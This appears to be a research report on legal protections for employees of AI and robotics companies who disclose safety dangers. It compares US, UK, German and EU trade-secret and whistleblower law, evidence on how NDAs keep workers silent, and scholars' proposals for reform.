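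Germany implemented the directive through its Trade Secrets Act (GeschGehG), which took effect on 26 April 2019. The justice ministry's draft would have required whistleblowers to act with the intention of protecting the public interest. Critics called this a test of a person's convictions. They also feared that prosecutors could search newsrooms before considering the journalists' justification.

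Parliament changed both features. Under § 5 as enacted, a disclosure that meets the conditions falls outside the law's prohibitions and needs no justification. The section covers revealing an unlawful act or "professional or other misconduct" if the disclosure is *suitable* for protecting the general public interest. A court can judge suitability from the documents and who received them, without deciding what motivated the worker.

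The section was meant to cover conduct that is lawful but unethical. In its explanatory memorandum, the German government said that misconduct can include child labour and harmful production conditions in countries that permit them, and systematic, dishonest tax avoidance. By analogy, a company might commit misconduct by selling a foreign police force a surveillance system that it knows misidentifies people, even if no law forbids the sale.

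The memorandum guides judges without binding them, and "other misconduct" remains vague. People disagree about which lawful AI projects are unethical, and a worker's sincere moral objection to a project does not by itself make it misconduct. An employer could also argue that Germany went too far by dropping the purpose test. The directive sets a minimum level of protection for secrets, and German judges must interpret national law in line with it as far as they can, so they could again consider the worker's motive.

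The opening words of § 5 may protect workers who disclose hazards that are nobody's fault. They exempt disclosures that protect "a legitimate interest" and then introduce the misconduct rule with "in particular", which makes misconduct only one example. A judge could treat people's physical safety as a legitimate interest. But the GeschGehG leaves rights and duties under employment law unaffected, so a worker who wins on § 5 may still have to fight her dismissal separately.

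### What the Whistleblower Directive adds

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, deals with dismissal, contracts and trade secrets together. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former workers. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true and falls within the directive's scope.

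A worker who meets the conditions has not broken any restriction on disclosure if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Article 21(7) applies this to lawsuits over trade secrets and lets her ask the court to dismiss the case. It also makes the disclosure lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive, so she does not have to satisfy the purpose test in Article 5(b). No employment contract or NDA can waive these rights.

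The directive also settles, for Europe, much of what is disputed in American law about copying. A worker is not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was a "self-standing criminal offence", such as hacking. An evaluator who copied a test log she could open for her job would usually be protected if she needed the log to reveal the breach. If she also copied the model's weights, she could be liable for that, because the directive does not excuse unnecessary acts.

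If her employer then punishes her, she only has to show that she made the report and suffered harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Member states must also penalise anyone who brings "vexatious proceedings" against a whistleblower, which could deter a company from suing just to exhaust her savings.

All of this applies only if the report falls within the directive's **material scope**, meaning it concerns a breach of EU law in one of the listed areas. These include product safety, transport safety, consumer protection, personal data and network security. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules, so a worker can report a company that complies with the wording of a safety law but undermines its purpose. A danger with no connection to a listed area is not covered unless national law extends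 protection to it.

The directive's listed areas do not include rules on workers' health and safety, although it requires the Commission to consider adding them. An engineer could rely on the directive when reporting that a robot's design breaches EU product law, but it might not protect her for reporting that colleagues stand too close to the robot. The directive also does not affect member states' responsibility for national security or their rules on classified information, which limits its use in military robotics.

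A worker can report inside the company or go directly to an authority, as she prefers. An authority normally has three months to give her feedback, or six in justified cases. If she contacts the wrong one, it must forward the report securely to the right one. She can make a public disclosure in any of these situations:

- she reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time
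- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage would be irreversible
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority may be colluding with the company.

The second situation matters most for an AI model that is days from release. If the company plans to publish the weights, nobody can recall them afterwards, so a worker has a good argument that the damage would be irreversible. She still has to identify a breach of EU law, because urgency alone does not bring a danger within the directive's scope.

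### Reporting breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. This protection began on 2 August 2026. Before then, the Commission warned that workers who broke an NDA to report a breach of the Act had no legal protection, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) noted an exception for breaches that also violated another EU law within the directive's scope.

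The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before Article 87 was due to apply, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. Its text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), left Article 87 and its start date unchanged but postponed many of the duties that a worker might want to report a company for breaking. Rules for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and policing now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

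In December 2026, therefore, a worker can report a prohibited practice, such as certain kinds of manipulation, or a breach of the duties on developers of general-purpose models. She can also report a chatbot that fails to tell users it is an AI, because the transparency rules began to apply on the same day as Article 87, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so a company that ignores them is not yet in breach of them.

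The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models close much of the gap in American law. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. Releasing Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack-planning model in the EU with its weak safeguards may well breach Article 55, which would bring a report within the directive, whereas it is highly uncertain whether releasing it in the United States would break any law. The Act is less clear about a model that a company uses only internally, since most of its duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market.

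The Omnibus complicated this for robots by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply to high-risk systems. Article 87, the Act's whistleblower provision, is not one of them, so an engineer worried about the AI that controls an industrial robot's safety functions may be unable to rely on it. She can still report a breach of the EU's machinery rules, because the Whistleblower Directive covers product safety directly. It would be safer for her report to name both the machinery rules and the AI Act, in case a court decides that Article 87 does not apply.

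Some member states might also be late in extending their whistleblower laws to the AI Act, according to the guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Germany had already missed the deadline to carry out the Whistleblower Directive, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered it to pay €34 million. A worker in a country that is late could argue that Article 87 protects her anyway, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies without national legislation. Her employer would reply that the protections themselves are in a directive, which does not normally bind private companies until a state turns it into national law.

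The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has run a reporting channel since November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is open to people with a professional connection to a model developer or to a provider of AI systems that the office supervises. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and should tell the person within fourteen whether it can handle the case. A separate tool for complaints from the public is not anonymous, so it matters which form a worker uses.

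Reports to an EU body qualify for the directive's protection on the same terms as reports to a national authority. The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises, including inspections and orders to keep data and documents. These powers could reduce a worker's need to copy evidence, because if she tells the office which log is at risk and where it is, the office can order the company to preserve it.

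An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel if she has the required professional connection, but European law may give her little protection if her American employer fires or sues her. The US federal trade-secret immunity does not cover reports to European officials. Anonymity may be her best protection, but her employer could easily identify her if only a handful of people have seen the document she attaches.

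### *Guja* and *Halet*

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects whistleblowers' freedom of expression. The Convention binds the United Kingdom and every EU member state, so their courts have to respect Article 10 when they punish a whistleblower or uphold a dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, applies the Convention.

Iacob Guja was head of the press department at the Moldovan prosecutor general's office. He gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians and officials were pressing prosecutors over a case against police officers, and he lost his job. In *Guja v Moldova* (2008), the court found that the dismissal had violated Article 10. It considered:

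- whether he had another effective way to report the problem
- how much public interest the information had
- whether it was authentic
- how much damage the disclosure caused
- whether he acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was.

A whistleblower can lose on authenticity alone. In *Gawlik v Liechtenstein* (2021), a hospital doctor told prosecutors that a colleague had been killing patients. He had relied on electronic records without checking the paper files, which would have shown him that his suspicion was unfounded. The court upheld his dismissal even though he had not acted from improper motives. A safety researcher who reports an alarming result without rerunning a quick test could lose for the same reason.

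*Halet v Luxembourg* (2023) extended protection for disclosures about lawful conduct. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies, which helped show how those companies reduced their tax bills through legal arrangements with the Luxembourg authorities. A Luxembourg appeal court fined him €1,000, reasoning that the documents revealed nothing essential or new and that the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest in disclosing them.

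A smaller panel of the human rights court accepted that reasoning in 2021. In February 2023 the Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, overturned the result by 12 votes to 5. It kept the six *Guja* criteria but revised how judges should apply them. Information can be in the public interest if it reveals unlawful acts, conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, or a matter that provokes serious public debate about possible harm. The case for disclosure is strongest when the conduct is illegal and weakest when the information only raises a matter for debate.

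The Grand Chamber also said that judges weighing the damage from a disclosure should consider harm not only to the employer but also to its clients and to the public's interest in professional secrecy. PwC had suffered some harm to its reputation, and its clients had a right to expect confidentiality. But the court gave more weight to the public debate about corporate tax, even though an earlier leak had already started it. It ordered Luxembourg to pay Halet €15,000 in compensation and €40,000 for his legal costs.

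Under *Halet*, an engineer can add evidence to a debate that is already under way, so an AI company cannot defeat her simply by pointing out that chatbots are known to be potentially dangerous. The court also accepted that someone revealing *lawful* practices may have good reason to go directly to the press, because managers who regard a practice as normal business are unlikely to correct it. However, Halet did not win until a little over ten years after the leak, and five of the seventeen judges dissented.

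### Breadth and predictability

A rule can cover many dangers and still be of little use to a worker who must decide within days whether to speak, so the following comparison includes what the worker would have to guess before speaking.

| | Covers a danger that breaks no law | Allows disclosure to the press | What the worker must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal immunity | No | No | Whether a judge will read "solely" strictly |
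| English public-interest defence | Yes | Yes, if the public interest requires it | How a judge will weigh secrecy against disclosure |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes, if it threatens anyone's health or safety | Yes, under stricter conditions | Whether a tribunal will think it reasonable to go beyond a regulator |
| Germany's § 5 | Probably, if the company's conduct is seriously unethical | Yes | What counts as misconduct |
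| Whistleblower Directive | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of a covered EU law | Yes, after a failed report or in specified emergencies | Whether a covered law applies |
| *Halet* | Yes, with less weight than illegal conduct | Yes | How judges will balance six criteria |

For confidential reports to an authority, the Whistleblower Directive is both broader and more predictable than the American immunity, because it has no "solely" condition and covers NDAs, copying and dismissal as well as trade secrets. The British Act is similarly clear about warnings to an employer. Broader protection does become less predictable when a worker goes to the press about something lawful, because nobody has found a way to protect that disclosure without asking a judge to weigh the interests afterwards.

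The EU has made such weighing less necessary by making more dangers illegal. Its general product-safety rules forbid companies to sell unsafe consumer products, so an engineer who finds that a household robot can crush a child's hand can usually report it as a violation, without needing a judge to agree that her company behaved unethically. Her case would be harder if the danger came from an unreleased AI model that her company used only for its own research.

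## How much does fear of legal action keep workers silent?

A new legal defence will produce more warnings only if fear of legal action helps keep workers quiet. The effect of that fear is hard to measure because a worker who stays silent usually leaves no record. The best evidence comes from American states that limited NDAs, where economists could compare what workers disclosed before and after the change. It suggests that broad NDAs suppress bad news, but most of the evidence concerns ordinary workplace problems rather than dangerous technology.

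### What workers wrote after states limited NDAs

In 2019 and 2020, laws took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. California's was the broadest, because it covered any unlawful act in the workplace and applied to agreements already signed. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) looked for the laws' effects in millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers from one to five stars.

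The researchers compared the change in ratings between industries where NDAs are common and industries where they are rarer, then checked whether the same difference appeared in other states. A simple before-and-after comparison could have been misleading, because the same states were also passing other laws against harassment. To estimate how common NDAs were, the researchers used a survey of about 33,000 workers. In professional, scientific and technical services, 70% of workers reported having one, compared with 41% in construction.

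Ratings fell most in industries where more workers have NDAs, as the theory predicted. The estimated drop was 0.27 stars for an industry in which every worker has an NDA, compared with one in which nobody does. Since about 60% of workers have one, the average effect was 0.27 × 0.6, or 0.16 stars, nearly 5% of the average rating. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on the drawbacks of their jobs and no more on the good points. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%, from a base of about 2% of reviews. People who left poor ratings became 23% less likely to hide their job title, which suggests that they worried less about their employer identifying them.

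The version published in 2026 reports slightly larger effects, with ratings down about 6% and mentions of harassment up 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

Workers also gave lower ratings for aspects of work such as career opportunities, which usually have little to do with lawbreaking. They may have responded to a general message that it was now safer to speak, without knowing exactly what the laws covered. News coverage seems to have helped spread that message, because the estimated effect on ratings shrank by a fifth when Sockin and colleagues accounted for articles about NDAs.

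Reporting a hazard to an official is a bigger step than posting an anonymous review. The same economists estimated that complaint-driven inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, rose by 43%. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change, and the COVID-19 pandemic gave workers new reasons to complain. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, did find a statistically significant increase in OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

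Some workers may also have talked to reporters. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that companies in states that weakened NDAs received more press coverage, and that the coverage became more negative in tone. The increase was concentrated among large employers that the press already followed closely.

Laws restricting NDAs may have made workplaces safer. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), examines 13 states that passed such laws between 2018 and 2020. Workplace safety improved in those states, and companies filled vacancies faster there than at their own sites elsewhere.

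None of this shows what would happen if an engineer could safely disclose a secret test log, because the state laws left trade secrets protected. The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so workers may have spoken more freely because they were less afraid of a lawsuit, of losing their jobs, or of both.

### What well-known whistleblowers feared

Beri and Baker (2026) instead studied people who did speak. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, they drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to establish what had encouraged each person to speak and what had held them back.

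Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure counts only clear cases, and the upper one adds every case with missing evidence. The missing evidence also makes it hard to rank the deterrents.

| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
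| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Concern about harming the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Fear of legal consequences seems to have been less common than fear of retaliation, but the true number could be between 5 and 18. The category is also broad, and a fifth of the cases came from intelligence work, where workers are more likely to face prosecution for revealing government secrets than a company's trade-secret suit.

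The larger problem is that the sample includes only people who spoke up, so the more effectively a threat silences people, the fewer of its targets will appear in it. In a hypothetical group of 100 workers who discover a danger, half fear a lawsuit. Five of the fearful workers speak up, as do 25 of the others. A researcher who studied the 30 who spoke up would find that only five had feared a lawsuit, the same number as in the table. Yet if the fearful workers had spoken up as readily as the others, there would have been 20 more warnings.

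The sample also favours well-known whistleblowers. Someone who sends a regulator a useful report and keeps their job is unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, which probably reflects the choice of cases. Beri and Baker acknowledge these problems. They also looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish.

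Their findings on motives are more useful for drafting a law. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge. Many people with a sincere concern would therefore struggle to meet a rule that required pure motives, as a strict reading of "solely" in the federal trade-secret immunity might.

### When money helps

Paying whistleblowers may be unnecessary if most of them act partly on principle. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested this in an experiment published in 2010, which Katyal (2018) summarises in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. About 2,000 employees read about a company that was cheating the government on a construction contract by overcharging and undersupplying, which put the public at some risk. They predicted what they and others would do under different legal rules, including a duty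 to report, protection from retaliation and a financial reward.

When people found the misconduct morally offensive, a duty to report could be enough, and offering money could be useless or even counterproductive. Money had more influence when the misconduct seemed minor and people felt little moral pressure to report it.

An evaluator who thinks a model could help someone make a biological weapon is probably closer to the first situation. She may already want to speak and need only a safe way to do it. A reward might be more useful for encouraging reports of less dramatic problems, such as missing entries in a safety log. But the participants were predicting what they would do in an imaginary case, with no job at stake. The company in the story was also plainly breaking the law, so the experiment offers little evidence about lawful dangers.

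Beri and Baker are more favourable to rewards. They recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps more than the 10 to 30% that the SEC pays. Their own cases are a poor test of rewards, because only four of the 30 people had used a process that could have paid them. They rely instead on other experiments, which generally show that rewards increase reporting but give conflicting results on whether money weakens moral motives. A worker who reports a lawful danger would also get nothing, since there would be no penalty to share.

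### The claim that tips reveal 40% of frauds

Supporters of whistleblower laws often say that employees' tips reveal about 40% of frauds. Ganz and Koch (2026) use this figure in *AI Whistleblowing Law* to argue for protecting AI workers, and contrast it with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite Katyal, who took both numbers from a February 2017 *San Francisco Chronicle* story.

The numbers match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips uncovered 39.1% of the cases. About half of those tips came from employees, and the rest came from others, such as customers and suppliers. Employee tips therefore uncovered nearer 20% of the cases.

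Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about safety. It covers only detected frauds, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden. The survey also concerned people who had cheated their own employers, and employers usually welcome tips about employees who steal from them. An evaluator who reports that her company is about to release a dangerous model is accusing the company itself, which may have a reason to sue her.

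### What staff at AI companies say

There is little direct evidence from AI companies. AIWI and Coventry University designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns, and available reporting channels. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public as of December 2026. Employees with a grievance may be more willing to take part, which could skew the results.

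The evidence so far comes from interviews. Many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system, according to a campaign appeal titled *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A defence against lawsuits would not reassure that person. Interviews gathered for a campaign cannot establish how common such views are.

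The design of a reporting channel can make workers distrust it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channel runs through its legal team, which would also respond on the company's behalf. An employee might reasonably wonder whether those lawyers would treat her report as a safety problem or use it to prepare for a dispute with her.

Some engineers may never choose a reporting channel at all. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research in which workplace culture kept engineers from acting on risks they recognised. The researchers plan to test this finding with a larger survey.

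Ganz and Koch call the belief that nobody will act "the primary deterrent to whistleblowing". The 30 cases do not clearly support that ranking, since doubt that anyone would act, fear of retaliation and social pressure were about equally common. But the belief could matter a great deal in AI, where a worker may not know of any agency with the expertise to understand her report and the power to act on it.

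### Lawsuits, dismissal, equity and visas

An AI engineer can lose a great deal without being sued. According to the self-reported Anthropic figures mentioned earlier, an engineer with median pay receives roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity. Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff work at will, meaning the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. Ganz and Koch think a worker who wins a retaliation case could probably recover lost equity under existing case law, but they want legislation to make this explicit. The worker would still have to manage without the money until she won.

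Workers on employer-sponsored visas may also fear having to leave the country, which would make it harder to pursue a claim against the employer. Ganz and Koch propose letting them stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe the conduct they reported took place. Research on other workers suggests this fear can affect safety. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* links immigration enforcement to fewer complaints from workers and more dangerous workplaces, though well-paid engineers on visas may react differently.

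Protecting workers from retaliatory firing can make workplaces safer even if trade-secret law stays the same. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied states that stopped employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming injury compensation, and found that injuries fell substantially. Because the rule protected both activities, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from whistleblowing.

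Publicity can also encourage reports without any change in workers' rights. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) used OSHA's cutoff for deciding which safety violations to publicise. After a press release, tips rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry. The extra tips led to more inspections and fewer injuries. The effect was larger in counties with stronger protections for employees, so publicity may work best when workers also have legal rights to rely on.

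The closest evidence on lawsuits themselves comes from anti-SLAPP laws, which let a defendant ask a court to dismiss a suit over public speech early. According to deHaan and colleagues, a 2025 study by Böke and colleagues found that these laws led to more credible negative disclosures by employees. Because anti-SLAPP laws do not change employment contracts, this result is more direct evidence of fear of litigation than the NDA studies are. But it concerns lawsuits over speech in general, not trade-secret claims specifically.

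Fear of legal action is hard to separate from other fears in surveys because a single agreement can create several of them. deHaan and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Chan and colleagues in which employees obeyed broad NDAs because they expected that breaking them would lead to litigation, loss of severance pay, damage to their reputation and difficulty finding another job. OpenAI's exit agreements similarly tied equity that workers had already earned to a promise of silence.

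No published study appears to have isolated how much the fear of a trade-secret suit keeps workers silent. The effect of the federal immunity is hard to study because it began nationwide on a single day in 2016, leaving no unaffected states for comparison.

An experiment like Feldman and Lobel's could separate these fears. Researchers could show AI engineers the same alarming test result, then tell some that they would keep their job and equity if they reported it, some that they would be immune from a trade-secret suit, and some that they would have both protections. The engineers would still be predicting their own behaviour, but their answers would indicate whether immunity encourages more of them to report once their jobs and equity are safe.

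## What changes have legal scholars proposed?

Legal scholars have proposed narrowing the definition of a trade secret, making more use of the federal immunity, adding a defence that weighs the public interest, and limiting the contracts that keep workers quiet. Most of these scholars were thinking about biased algorithms, toxic chemicals or workplace harassment, so their ideas need some adapting to fit unsafe robots or AI models.

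### Secrets that no competitor could use

Trade-secret law developed to stop businesses from taking each other's formulas, designs and customer lists. Charles Tait Graves, a practising lawyer and adjunct law professor, and Sonia Katyal, who teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that companies now also use it to hide information that has little to do with competition. In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (2021), they call this practice "seclusion" and object that a company's wish to protect its reputation does not give it an intellectual property right.

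One of their examples concerns workplace injury records. In 2018 and 2019 the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation, sued the Department of Labor for records that employers had submitted. The department argued for keeping them secret because a rival could work out a business's capacity from its head count and hours worked, or estimate its insurance costs from its accidents and then underbid it. It made similar arguments on behalf of Amazon. Federal judges in California rejected these arguments in 2020 because the government's own rules let employees obtain the records and share them with anyone.

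They also take an example from the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba. ShotSpotter, a company whose sensors record gunfire in more than ninety jurisdictions, claimed that even the locations of the shots were a trade secret, and its chief executive asked cities not to give the data to journalists.

Graves and Katyal think that defendants could defeat many such claims without new legislation. Only an owner or licensee can sue under the DTSA, and they doubt that a company can own the fact that it broke the law. For example, a company that leaks a chemical into a river may own the chemical's formula, but not the fact that it leaked. A trade secret must also derive economic value from being unknown to competitors. A rival may tell customers about a company's negligence, but cannot use that information to make a better product.

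Graves and Katyal do not accept that a list of injuries is a trade secret, because the company never owned the facts in it. A company might reply that a compilation can be a trade secret even if the individual facts in it are not. Graves and Katyal accept that argument for a process that combines known steps in a valuable new way.

They also want judges to make companies identify each secret precisely, instead of claiming whole files. California already requires a company to do this with "reasonable particularity" before it can demand evidence from the defendant. A strict rule like this might have helped Martin Tripp, because Tesla's complaint did not specify which secrets he had allegedly revealed.

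These arguments would protect journalists and researchers as well as employees, and they do not depend on who receives the information. But they are weaker for test results than for injury records, because even a failed experiment can be valuable to a rival. The distinction between a leak and a formula might partly solve this problem by letting a worker reveal that a robot can fracture a skull, but not the motor settings and force measurements that prove it.

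Defeating the trade-secret claim would also leave the worker's NDA in place. Graves and Katyal found that after Congress created the immunity in 2016, some employers sued whistleblowers for breach of contract or for civil wrongs other than misappropriation, apparently to avoid the immunity. They suggest that workers' lawyers answer the non-contract claims by arguing that they are really trade-secret claims, to which the immunity applies. This argument is available in most states because the uniform act displaces other civil claims based on the same misuse of information. It does not work against contract claims, because the act does not displace contractual remedies.

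### Exposing biased algorithms through the existing immunity

In her earlier article on private accountability, Katyal proposed using the federal immunity as it stands. She worried that an algorithm can discriminate against people who never find out. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge against Facebook, alleging that its tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. A woman who never saw an advertisement would not know she had grounds to complain. Outsiders could not inspect the software, because companies increasingly relied on secrecy after the Supreme Court made software harder to patent.

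Katyal did not expect legislators to act soon, so she looked for people who already had access. A company's employees can see the algorithm, the data used to train it and its effects. She gives several reasons for thinking that the immunity suits them:

- The secret stays among people with duties of confidentiality, as Menell intended, and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration already handle trade secrets routinely.
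- The report comes from someone who understands the system, and a lawyer or official can check it before anyone takes legal action.

- The immunity covers a suspected violation of any law, whereas many whistleblower statutes cover one subject, such as securities fraud.
- A company that knows its employees can report it has a reason to check its algorithms for discrimination, even when it is unclear whether a particular result would be illegal.

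Her examples include Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to perform differently in emissions tests than on the road. Outsiders could not examine the software because it was proprietary. In New Jersey, a court ordered the maker of a breath-testing machine to disclose its code. The program's detection of catastrophic errors was switched off, so it could seem to work while running invalid instructions. An engineer who knew about either problem would have been well placed to tell an official.

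The proposal's value for AI safety depends on how much "violation of law" covers. Katyal points to the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair as well as deceptive business practices, so it can apply to a company that has said nothing false. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Selling a household robot without warning that it can fracture a skull could plausibly meet that test, in which case an engineer could report it.

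This reading works less well for products that consumers don't buy. The Act offers little help to someone worried about a military drone, or about an AI model that a company uses only for its own research. If a company openly tells customers that its model can plan cyberattacks, an engineer could argue that releasing it is unfair to the people criminals will attack, but that argument stretches the Act much further than the robot example does.

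Even under a broad reading, a lawful danger is not a violation. Suppose a hiring algorithm rejects more women than men, and an engineer does not know whether the company has a legal justification. She can report her suspicion, but she could not if she had concluded that the algorithm was legal. Katyal's proposal therefore helps workers who are unsure about the law more than those who are sure that the law does not prohibit the danger.

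Katyal herself also notes that reading source code reveals little about what a system will do, because its behaviour depends on data too, so investigators need to run it. A lawyer or official may have to hire an expert for that. The statute does not mention experts, and she suggests that the immunity might have to extend to them. This matters even more for today's AI models than for the algorithms she discussed, because an attorney general's office may have nobody who can evaluate them.

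Companies could also respond by letting fewer employees see sensitive material. Katyal quotes a lawyer who observed that "individuals cannot disclose if they have no access to the information." She does not fully answer this point, and presents the immunity as a first step that could work alongside audits and published impact statements.

### A fair-use defence for trade secrets

In *Trade Secret Fair Use*, law professor Varadarajan (2014) proposed a defence that would not require any violation of law. Copyright law excuses some unauthorised copying that benefits society, such as a teacher copying part of a book for a class or a comedian parodying a song. Varadarajan argued that trade-secret law needs a similar defence for people who greatly improve on a secret or who reveal a danger to the public.

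She wrote after a chemical spill in early 2014 left 300,000 people in West Virginia without usable water. Freedom Industries, the supplier responsible, treated the composition of its coal-processing chemicals as a trade secret. It delayed disclosing information for almost two weeks, until the state ordered it to. Publishing the formula on the first day might have helped doctors and residents, but trade-secret law had no clear rule to excuse an employee who did so.

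Under Varadarajan's proposal, a judge would weigh four factors:

- **The purpose of the use.** Educating the public counts in the defendant's favour, and a commercial purpose usually counts against them.
- **The nature of the secret.** Technical information, such as a manufacturing process, gets more protection than business information, such as prices.
- **The substantiality of the secret.** The judge compares the secret with both sides' products, mainly to see how much the defendant has improved on it.
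- **The effect on the owner.** The judge considers harm to the owner's market and to its incentive to innovate.

The defendant has to prove that the use was fair. If they do, the judge decides whether they should pay a reasonable royalty. Someone who used the secret to build a much better product would normally pay, while someone who disclosed it to inform the public about health or safety would normally pay nothing.

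Suppose an engineer gives a newspaper a test report on a household robot. The report includes a one-page summary of how often the robot failed to stop for a child-sized dummy, and an appendix with its obstacle-detection code. Her purpose counts in her favour, because she is not paid for the disclosure and wants to warn parents. The nature of the information counts against her, because test data and code are technical. This is awkward, since most evidence that a machine is dangerous will be technical.

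The comparison of products hardly fits the engineer's case, because she has not made a product. A judge could adapt this factor by asking how much of the company's secret she revealed, which would strongly favour the summary over the code. The effect on the owner also favours the summary. Varadarajan would ignore sales that a company loses because the public learns of a danger, just as copyright law ignores sales that a novel loses to a bad review, but she would count the harm if a rival copied the code. The engineer would probably have a defence for the summary but not for the appendix, unless she could show that the summary was useless without it.

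The four factors leave out some questions that British and European judges ask about whistleblowers, such as whether the engineer warned anyone in authority first and whether she checked that the result was right. Varadarajan's list is not meant to be complete, so an American judge could add these questions, but copyright cases would offer no guidance on how much weight to give them. Graves and Katyal think the defence may best suit disputes over repairing products, where the defendant is usually a customer or a repair business.

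The main objection is that nobody can predict how a judge will balance the factors. Companies might then spend more on guarding their secrets or invest less in research. Varadarajan replies that fixed factors reduce the uncertainty and that people will learn which cases usually succeed. She also thinks some companies might patent their inventions instead, which would make them public. Her reply is weakest in the early years, before there are any rulings to study.

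A robot maker could also argue that it will test less, or record less, if its engineers can publish the failures. That concern is serious, but it applies to any rule that helps whistleblowers. Legal duties to test and keep records would address it better than secrecy.

Varadarajan wanted judges to create the defence themselves because she expected industry lobbying to block legislation. Judges had developed fair use in copyright long before Congress wrote it into the statute in 1976. The DTSA, passed in 2016, has made it harder for judges to create a trade-secret defence in the same way. A judge hearing a claim under the Act could reasonably infer that Congress considered whistleblowers and chose to protect only confidential reports and sealed court filings.

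### Writing the balance into a statute

Graves and Katyal suggest that legislators could add a balancing clause to trade-secret statutes. It would direct judges to consider:

- how closely the information relates to competition in the market
- how strong the claim of secrecy is, including whether others could easily discover the information or whether it will soon lose its value
- how much disclosure someone is asking for
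- which public interests are at stake
- whether a more limited disclosure would be enough, for example by removing some details or restricting who can see them.

This clause suits the leaked robot test better than the fair-use factors do. It directly addresses competition and public interest, and does not require the engineer to have improved anything. It also points to a sensible compromise, in which the public learns the failure rate and only investigators see the code. However, it seems designed for a judge deciding what to release, so an engineer who has already gone to a newspaper would learn only afterwards that she should have removed the appendix.

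The clause builds on thin trade secrecy, an idea Graves developed with the legal scholar Robin Feldman. A secret is thin if it barely qualifies for protection, because it has little economic value or took little effort to create. A strong public interest could outweigh a thin secret more easily. A home robot's failure rate might be a thin secret, but the weights of an advanced AI model would not be.

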